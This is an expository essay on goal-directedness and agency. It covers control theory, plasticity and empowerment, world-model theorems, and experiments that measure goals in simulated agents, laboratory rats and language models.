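There is also a general limit on how much observation can improve control. Engineers call control open-loop if the controller acts without observing the system, and closed-loop if its actions depend on what it observes. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, measure success by how much the controller reduces the system's entropy, that is, by how much more predictable it makes the system. They show that each bit of information the controller gathers can reduce the entropy by at most one bit more than open-loop control could. In symbols,

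ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C)

where ΔH is the reduction in entropy and I(X; C) is the information that the controller C has about the system's state X.

For example, suppose a lamp is equally likely to be on or off, which is 1 bit of entropy, and we want it off. We have a button that toggles it. If we can't see the lamp, pressing the button leaves its state as uncertain as before, so open-loop control achieves nothing. If we can see it, we have 1 bit of information and can make sure it is off. With a sensor that is right 90% of the time, we have 0.53 bits, and the lamp ends up off 90% of the time. Its entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47, exactly as much as the limit allows.

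If we can also cut the power, we can turn the lamp off without looking, so feedback adds nothing. The bound limits how much an observation can add to what a controller can achieve without one, so it does not imply that the controller must observe the system.

*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* adds that the term for open-loop control has to be the largest reduction possible from any starting distribution, not only the actual one, because an observation changes the distribution the controller faces. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) mentions work showing a similar limit in living cells, where the number of signalling events restricts how well a cell can control fluctuations in its numbers of molecules.

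Reducing entropy does not always increase utility, however. A controller that always left the lamp on would reduce the entropy just as much as one that always left it off. An observation can also carry information that is useless for a particular goal. In the maze with cheese on the left 80% of the time, the 70% smell gives the mouse about 0.08 bits about where the cheese is, but does not improve its chance of finding the cheese.

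### Choosing blind

An agent can pursue a goal without currently observing its environment, because the formula for expected utility does not require the agent's beliefs to come from current observation. Suppose the lights go out and a woman reaches to her left for a torch because she keeps it there. She can't see the torch, but her reach is goal-directed even if someone has moved it, because she chose by expected utility using what she already believed.

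A defender of the sensing requirement can reply that the woman saw the torch on the day she put it there. The same reply applies to many other cases. A mouse that goes left without smelling anything may have learned over many visits that the cheese is usually on the left, and whoever set the light-insensitive machine to hit the luminous object presumably knew where the object was.

For inherited behaviour, the sensing may have happened before the animal existed. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* describes natural selection as a long process of "pre-decision", in which recurring patterns in the environment fix in advance how an organism will respond. But the paper uses this to argue against treating such organisms as agents, because an organism whose responses are already fixed by natural selection no more causes its own behaviour than a robot lawnmower does. The dispute over whether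 the goal belongs to the animal or to the process that shaped it is the same as the dispute over which of them adapts.

Even the weaker requirement, that information about the world must have reached the policy at some time and by some route, may be too strong. Imagine a mouse born, by pure chance, with the belief that cheese is always on the left. If it goes left because it expects cheese there, it is acting for the cheese, although it never received any information about where the cheese is. Past sensing explains why a blind policy works well, when it does, but does not determine whether the agent chose the policy for its expected consequences.

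### Three verdicts on a mouse that always goes left

The three views of goal-directedness treat a blind policy differently. Suppose the cheese is in the left arm 80% of the time and the mouse always goes left. The experimenter may block the mouse's nose, or let it smell the cheese with 70% or 90% reliability.

| What the mouse can smell | Expected utility of always going left | Best attainable | Optimal for cheese, with true beliefs? | Goal-directedness towards cheese (MEG) |
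|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes | 1 bit |
| A 70% reliable smell | 0.8 | 0.8 | Yes | 1 bit |
| A 90% reliable smell | 0.8 | 0.9 | No | 0.42 bits |

On the as-if view, a blind policy can be optimal. If a mouse ignores a smell that is 90% accurate, we can't describe it as both wanting cheese and having true beliefs, but we can still describe it as wanting cheese and underestimating the smell's accuracy.

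On the predictive view, the mouse scores the full bit as long as going left is the best choice whatever it smells. The score falls with the 90% smell because a mouse that wanted cheese should go right whenever the smell comes from the right. The best-fitting soft-optimal policy goes left 90% of the time when the smell is on the left but only 29% when it is on the right, so it predicts this mouse poorly on about a quarter of its visits. The measure therefore does not require an agent to sense anything, but an agent scores lower if it ignores a useful observation.

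The causal test does require sensing, but not at the moment of acting. If the experimenter moves the cheese to the right arm 80% of the time, a mouse that tastes what it finds can learn to go right, even if it smells nothing before it turns. A mouse that could neither smell nor taste, nor tell in any other way whether it had eaten, would keep going left. Kenton and colleagues consider only changes that an agent can learn about, and this mouse can learn about none, so the test gives no evidence that it is an agent.

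### Sensing the world and sensing success

People sometimes require that an agent sense whether it has reached its goal, as well as sensing its surroundings. This came up in an online argument about the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. One participant owned a Roomba that could detect an unusually dirty patch of floor and go over it until the heavy dirt was gone. It could not tell whether the whole room was clean, and it stopped only when its battery ran down or someone turned it off. He concluded that the Roomba had the purpose of removing heavy dirt, but that only its designers and owner had the purpose of cleaning the room. His opponent answered that the Roomba is for cleaning floors and has all the sensors it needs to do so.

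The owner proposed finding out a machine's own purposes by disturbing some variable and seeing whether the machine acts to cancel the disturbance. If we spill dirt in front of his Roomba, it will work on that patch for longer, so it controls heavy dirt. An increase in the room's overall dirtiness would not itself make it work for longer. This test is close to the causal test, and it distinguishes his model from one that kept going until it had found no dust anywhere for some time.

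The Roomba's inability to detect a clean room is not by itself a reason to deny that it pursues one. If a clean room is its only goal, it loses nothing by vacuuming a room that is already clean. A detector would be useful only if the Roomba had another use for its time or battery.

In the teleo-environments of the as-if theory, the agent wants a success signal to come at least once but never receives the signal. Until the first success, an agent that could see the signal would see "nothing" at every step, so it would learn no more than the agent without the signal already assumes. After the first success, its actions no longer affect its score. The value of sensing success is therefore exactly zero for this goal, though sensing other things may be valuable.

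An agent that makes many attempts can learn from signals of success. A mouse that could never taste the cheese would need some other way to learn which arm of the maze usually holds it, but it could still want the cheese.

### Plasticity and empowerment

Instead of asking whether a system senses, we can measure how far its observations influence it. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, call this influence plasticity. Over a series of steps, and leaving out some generality, it is

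plasticity = Σ I(observations up to step i; action i | earlier actions)

where each term is the information that the observations give about the next action, beyond what the earlier actions already give. Systems with blind policies have no plasticity. This includes systems that always do the same thing, and also systems whose actions depend only on how much time has passed or on what they did before.

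Empowerment is the same quantity measured from actions to later observations, under whichever available policy gives the system the most influence. A car with a full tank has more empowerment than one with an empty tank, because the driver can bring about more outcomes. Since the environment's outputs are the agent's inputs, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and vice versa. If Alice and Bob play poker and each sees only what the other does, Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment.

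In our basic maze, the smell-following mouse has a plasticity of 1 bit per visit, the careless mouse has 0.28 bits, and the mouse that always goes left has 0 bits. The mouse's empowerment over what it tastes is about 0.53 bits, but falls to 0 if both arms hold cheese.

Abel and colleagues prove that a system cannot have maximum plasticity and maximum empowerment over the same period. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse receives as much new information as possible. In the rightmost room, the lever fully controls the light, so the mouse learns nothing new by looking at it. In the rooms between, the mouse has some control over the light and also gets some new information from it.

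Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. This would be the clearest statement yet of the sensing requirement, but every system has zero plasticity in a deterministic environment, where each observation follows with certainty from what came before. A mouse that finds its way by sight through a fixed maze would therefore not count as an agent. They answer that such an environment could not have turned out otherwise, so the mouse has nothing to react to. They suggest that we could instead measure how observations influence the mouse's memory or beliefs. We could also choose the maze at random, which would make the mouse's plasticity positive.

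Their definition does help with the woman and her torch, because it lets us choose which observations and actions to compare. Her reach to the left shows no plasticity if we count only what she observes after the lights go out. It shows plasticity if we count what she saw earlier in the week, because she would have reached to the right if she had seen the torch there.

Plasticity is not enough for goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes against the smell is as plastic as one that always follows it, and so is one that follows the smell when both arms hold cheese. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) computed policies that maximise only plasticity. In one test, the agent had to cross one of two bridges. The first led to a room where every action sent it to a random place, and the second to a room where it could choose where to go. The agent went to the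 first room, where it had the most to react to but no control over where it went next. This would be sensible if we counted plasticity itself as utility, but a system that pursues anything else in the world needs its observations to help it choose between outcomes.

### What competent agents must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make a different argument in *General agents contain world models*. They prove that an agent competent at enough different goals must have learned how its environment works. They use "world model" to mean an estimate of the probability that each action leads from each state to each other state. The term is often used more loosely, as Zhu (2026) points out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, for anything from simulators to systems that generate observations and actions together.

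The proof gives the agent choices that reveal what it knows. Suppose a mouse on ice ends up in the left arm three times in four when it tries to go left. We offer it a goal that it can reach in two ways. It can press a red lever first and succeed if at most k of its next 20 attempts to go left work, or press a blue lever first and succeed if more than k do.

| k | Chance of success with red | Chance of success with blue | Best choice |
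|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.38 | 0.62 | blue |
| 15 | 0.59 | 0.41 | red |

If the mouse always makes the best choice, it will switch from blue to red at 15. We can then estimate the probability as 15/20, or 0.75, just from the levers it presses. By repeating this for every state, action and next state, we can recover the whole model from the agent's policy.

The agent need not be perfect. If it succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the best possible probability at every goal of up to n steps, the error in each estimated probability P is at most

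√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.75 and n = 101, the error bound is 0.06 for a perfect agent and 0.09 for one that does half as well as possible. Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the recovered models were still accurate on average if the agents did well on most long goals.

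The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the rules never change. The agent must also see the full state and choose its actions deterministically. It must be competent at goals with several steps, because Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an agent concerned only with the next state may give no information about these probabilities. So our mouse, which has one turn and one goal, need not have a model in this sense. It always goes left, which is consistent with any probability of cheese on the left from a half upwards.

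The theorem shows that the information in a model is present in the agent's policy, so that someone else could extract it, but not that the agent plans with that model. Richens and colleagues distinguish this result from the older good regulator theorem, which people often cite as proof that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. They object that the "model" in that theorem can be a policy that takes the same action in every state, which is no evidence of knowing anything.

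### A model without senses

An agent can have such a model without being able to observe its surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments that the agent sees only in part, provided that δ is below one half. (An agent allowed to do only half as well as possible could toss a coin between the levers, and we would learn nothing from its choice.) The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent.

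Suppose our mouse cannot tell any place in the maze from any other. After pressing a lever, it can wander at random, and since it has unlimited time, it will eventually make its 20 attempts to go left from the right place. It does as well as a mouse that can see where it is, so the value of sensing is zero for these goals. But it still has to press the right lever at the start, which requires knowing how often an attempt to go left works.

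Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without realising it, because the goals concern the true states of the world, not the agent's observations. If the goals concerned observations instead, an agent to which everything looked the same could succeed without knowing anything about the world. He also thinks the result might fail if delays were penalised, since wandering at random would no longer be good enough.

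Having a world model is therefore different from sensing the world now. The wandering mouse has a model but senses nothing useful, although someone must tell it which goal to pursue. Conversely, a bacterium in chemotaxis constantly senses the chemical around it, but its rule for tumbling need not contain a map of where the food is.

An agent's model can come from earlier observation, design or evolution, and it stays useful as long as the environment works the same way. If the experimenter melts the ice, nearly every attempt to go left will work, but the wandering mouse will go on choosing between the levers as if one attempt in four failed. A mouse that could see which arm it ended up in would soon learn to choose differently.

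## Experiments that measure goal-directedness

We made up the mouse's behaviour in our examples, but researchers have applied these definitions to simulated agents, laboratory rats and language models. Two of the simulations are first demonstrations, in which the researchers chose the behaviour themselves and checked whether their method gave a sensible result.

### Six paths through a grid

Orseau and colleagues tested their method on a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The experimenter steers the triangle along a path, and the method calculates whether the path is more likely to have come from an agent or a device. The method assumes that an agent has the goal of reaching one of the balloons and makes mistakes at some unknown rate, while a device reacts only to the square in front of it and its own last move. A device can face 24 different situations,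 so there are more than 10^14 deterministic rules it could follow.

Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a family of models assigned to the path. A lower score means a better prediction, and a family that scores one point lower than another assigned the path about 2.7 times the probability.

| Path | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
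| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 if goals can change, 92.1 if not | agent only if goals can change |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device (92%) |

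The path to the blue balloon suggests that goal-directed behaviour need not be optimal. It takes nearly twice as many steps as necessary, but the odds still favour an agent by about 98,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the balloon outweighs the detours.

Whether an agent or a device better explains the fifth path depends on whether agents may change goals. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, the path is so inefficient that a device explains it better. Orseau and colleagues therefore also considered agents that occasionally change goals, with a probability that falls over time, and found that such an agent explains the path better than a device does.

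The method has to divide all the probability between agents and devices, even when neither family describes a path well. Guessing each move of the random path at random would have scored only 138.6 (lower is better), so both families fit it poorly, but devices still get 92% of the probability because they fit slightly less badly. The method's limited set of goals also affects the result for the wall-following path. Orseau and colleagues point out that the triangle could be said to want to avoid walls, but their agents could want only balloons, so the calculation did not test that goal.

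### Policies near a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure, MEG, in a simulated world called CliffWorld. An agent starts in one top corner of a 4 by 10 grid and has to reach the other top corner. A cliff runs along the top row between them, and with probability 0.3 the wind blows the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The goal is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

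They scored each policy with respect to these rewards. They also used a small neural network to search for the utility function over the squares that best predicted the policy, and scored the policy with respect to that function. Each score is a sum over all the decisions in a run, so only comparisons between scores matter.

In the first experiment, the agent took the best action except for a proportion of random ones.

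| Proportion of random actions (ε) | Score for the actual rewards | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the policy gets worse, as MacDermott and colleagues expected. But the score for the actual rewards is already very low at ε = 0.1, compared with 37.8 for a fully optimal policy in their other experiment. This is probably because of the kind of mistakes the agent makes. A soft-optimal agent rarely makes mistakes that lose much reward, while this one is as likely to err beside the cliff as anywhere else. To allow for such errors, we have to assume that the agent cares little about its rewards, and then we predict the rest of its behaviour badly. So an agent can get a positive score without being optimal, but a few mistakes that a soft-optimal agent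 would rarely make can remove most of its score.

In the second experiment, every policy was optimal and the task became easier, because the goal covered more squares.

| Goal squares in each direction | Score for the actual rewards | Score for the best utility function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

This bears on whether goal-directedness depends on the environment. When a task is easy, many policies do well at it, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The score for the actual rewards therefore halves as the task gets easier, although it rises slightly at the last step. The other score stays high because the optimal policy always leads to the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the policy better than the actual rewards do, so an observer who trusted the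 highest score would attribute too narrow a goal to the agent.

The search for a utility function can also miss the highest-scoring one. With one goal square, the utility functions it found scored 34.3 on average over several runs, while the actual rewards score 37.8. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the search's results as lower bounds.

### What rats want from a choice task

In *States as goal-directed concepts*, Amir, Niv and Langdon (2023) inferred goals from the behaviour of real animals. In their task, a rat sniffs an odour at a central port and then pokes its nose into a well on the left or the right to get sugar water. One odour means only the left well will give sugar water, another means only the right one will, and a third means either will. In each block of trials, one well is better because it delivers more liquid or delivers it sooner. The rat gets no cue about which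 well is better, and the arrangement changes between blocks.

The candidate goals combined three preferences with different weights:

w₁ × (large − small amounts) + w₂ × (short − long delays) + w₃ × (right − left pokes)

where each bracket counts how often the two things happened. Amir and colleagues divided this total by the number of trials and looked for the weights that made the result largest, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1.

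Suppose that in 100 trials a rat gets 30 more large amounts than small ones and 40 more short delays than long ones, and uses both wells equally. The best weights for amount, delay and side are then 0.6, 0.8 and 0, and the score is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5. But a rat that always poked the right-hand well, and got good and bad outcomes equally often, would score 1 for the goal of poking that well. Almost any record of behaviour gets a positive score for some weights, so a good fit alone is weak evidence of goal-directedness.

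Amir and colleagues therefore compared the rats with simulated ones that received the same odours and faced the same payoffs but chose wells at random. The real rats' weights for amount and delay were significantly larger, at the 1% level or better, while their weights for side did not differ significantly. The real rats' behaviour also fitted their best goals significantly better than the simulated rats' behaviour fitted theirs. This advantage disappeared when the weights were chosen at random.

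This result is more informative because the better well changes between blocks. If each well is the better one equally often, a rat gains nothing overall from a fixed habit of going left. To keep getting more liquid sooner, it has to change its choices when their consequences change, as the causal test requires, though it doesn't have to choose the better well every time. However, we can't tell from these scores whether the rats anticipated the outcomes or just repeated whichever choice had recently been rewarded, because the scores were compared only with random choice.

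### Language models that do less than they can

A weak agent that does its best can achieve less than a strong one that hardly tries. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by measuring how far a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

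A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than chance. The measure resembles bounded optimality, since the standard is what this particular model could achieve.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and the model can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 17.5 cm. The score is the model's improvement over a random pair, divided by the improvement its measuring ability allows. Suppose model A measures well enough to average 17.3 cm but averages only 16.5 cm. It scores 1.5/2.3 = 0.65. Model B measures badly and averages 16.2 cm, the most its measuring ability allows, so it scores 1 even though its towers are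 shorter than A's.

Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately to find out what a model could manage. For the tower task, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes the same errors and picks the two blocks that seem tallest. In three further tasks, the model had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height. In the first, it only had to name the best division. In the second, it also had to build the towers, while one action in five went wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. In the third, it had to measure the blocks as well.

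The experiments, run in spring 2025, covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models fell clearly short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. On the two tasks that required measuring, they seemed to fall slightly short, but the difference was within the margin of error.

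The most common failure was measuring too little. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and continued without measuring them again, although its output included a note that it probably should. Three of its readings were 10.2, 10.3 and 11.3 cm, although no block was taller than 10 cm. Averaging nine measurements of each block would have cut the typical error to a third of that of a single measurement.

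Models' goal-directedness scores didn't always match their performance. No model built the two towers perfectly when actions could go wrong, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very high on goal-directedness, because they built about as well as they did when building was the whole task. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers to order but did no better than the other models at the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but encouragement didn't bring it near its full ability.

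These results bear mainly on whether goal-directed behaviour must be optimal, since a model can score 1 with a poor outcome. They also show that an agent may fail to use its senses when this would help. The tasks had no penalty for measuring, so a model whose only goal was a tall tower should have kept measuring for as long as this could improve its choice.

The estimate of ability is the weakest part of the method. A model that makes little effort even when estimating a single block will seem less able than it is, and therefore more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks need less motivation than long ones. Otherwise, they argue, the models would have scored 1 or got worse simply because the text was longer, and they found that length did not explain the drop. The method also needs a task that divides into parts and a model that understands how the parts fit together.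 It gives no score where the model's abilities make no difference, as in our maze with cheese in both arms, because it would have to divide by zero.

### Judging an agent by its own map

An agent may also choose badly because it is wrong about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tries to detect this by looking inside GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model that receives a complete map of a maze as text and moves one square at a time towards a goal.

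The researchers varied the size of the maze from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and the density of its walls from no walls to a full labyrinth. The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in those with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model's success did not depend on the direction of the goal.

The researchers then added a key to the maze. When the key opened a door that blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another maze, two equally short routes led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs, compared with 76% in the same maze without a key. The researchers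 suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games.

To find out what the model represented about each maze, the researchers trained a second, smaller network to predict the contents of every square from the model's internal activity. This decoder got about 70% of squares right. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but was poor at finding walls. The researchers could then check whether a move that was wrong in the real maze would have been right on the decoded map.

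| Density of walls | Best moves in the real maze | Best moves on the decoded map | Mistakes that were best moves on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 94.6% | no mistakes |
| 0.2 | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| 0.4 | 88.9% | 90.0% | 82.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
| 0.8 | 84.4% | 75.4% | 47.8% |
| 1.0 | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Averaged over the five maze sizes, 58% of the mistakes were best moves on the decoded map. If the model was acting on that map, it made these mistakes by pursuing the goal with false beliefs, like a mouse that has the smell backwards. Judging it only by the real maze would then understate how goal-directed it was.

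I think this is a promising method, but the evidence is weaker than the 58% suggests. There are only four moves, so some of the matches could be coincidences. At most densities, the real maze also explains the model's moves better than the decoded map does. The researchers reply that the model's estimates of positions are uncertain, while their decoded map shows only one position for the model and one for the goal. When they allowed several likely positions, the decoded maps explained more moves than the real maze did. But allowing more positions also makes it easier for any move to count as good.

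It is also unclear whether the model uses this map. The researchers altered its internal activity to move the goal or the model's own position on the map. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Altering a single layer at the points where they had read the map had no effect.

They looked for plans in the same way, by training a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves at once. The decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned about its move and 66.5% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted the next five moves correctly 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. Longer plans and the map were both harder to decode after the reasoning. The researchers think reasoning may shift the model's representations from the whole maze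 towards its next move.

In all these experiments, the model could see the whole maze. When the researchers hid each square until the model came near it, the model walked into walls, retraced its steps needlessly and entered passages it had already found to be dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a stronger model, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. The researchers left these mazes for future work because they couldn't tell whether the mistakes came from a lack of ability or a lack of goal-directedness. We therefore learn little from the study about how an agent pursues a goal when it has to discover its surroundings as it goes.

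### Untested goals and environments

The researchers could tell that the useless key attracted the agent because they had put a key in the maze and counted the moves towards it. Otherwise, they would have recorded those moves as ordinary errors. Everitt and colleagues scored their models only for the goal in the instructions, so their tests could miss other goals in this way. They point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. A model with that goal would have a reason to stop measuring, and its low score would then reflect the pursuit of brevity as well as the instructed goal. The tests can't distinguish this from a lack of effort.

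Predicting what an agent will do in a new environment is difficult even if we know its goal. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove bounds on what we can conclude about an agent that always takes the best action according to its beliefs, and whose beliefs are correct for the environment where we observed it.

In the main example, an AI system whose goal is for patients to recover chooses between two treatments, A and B. We know how often each treatment works, both for patients with good blood pressure and for those without it. Doctors plan to use the system on patients who also take a drug that gives them all good blood pressure. We want to know which treatment it will choose.

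| Patients in the original environment | Share of patients | Recover with A | Recover with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good blood pressure | 40% | 50% | 100% |
| Poor blood pressure | 60% | 33% | 33% |

Although treatment B looks better, we have never seen how the second group responds when a drug corrects their blood pressure. The system might believe that A would then cure everyone in that group and B no one, in which case it would expect A to cure 0.2 + 0.6 = 80% of all patients and B to cure 40%. Or it might believe the opposite and expect B to cure everyone and A only 20%. The system's estimate of B's advantage can therefore be anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Both extremes fit everything it has done so far, so we can't say which treatment it will choose.

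We could predict the system's choice if the new environment were more like the old one. With the same recovery rates, B would certainly look better to the system if more than two-thirds of the original patients had good blood pressure, because the other patients' unknown responses could no longer outweigh B's known advantage. Bellot and colleagues also prove that watching an agent in several environments can narrow the range. Amin and Singh's experimenter avoids the problem altogether, because she can watch the agent in each new environment and assumes that it knows how that environment works.

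The range widens if we are less sure of the system's goal. Suppose its goal is its own idea of health instead of the test result we record, and we know only that the two agree at least 90% of the time when the test shows a patient is healthy. Bellot and colleagues calculate that the lower limit for B's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If we know nothing about how the two are related, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value. It also falls to −1 if the system learns that something about blood pressure has changed and we don't know what it believes the change to be. They prove that in this case we cannot rule out either treatment, however long we have watched the system.
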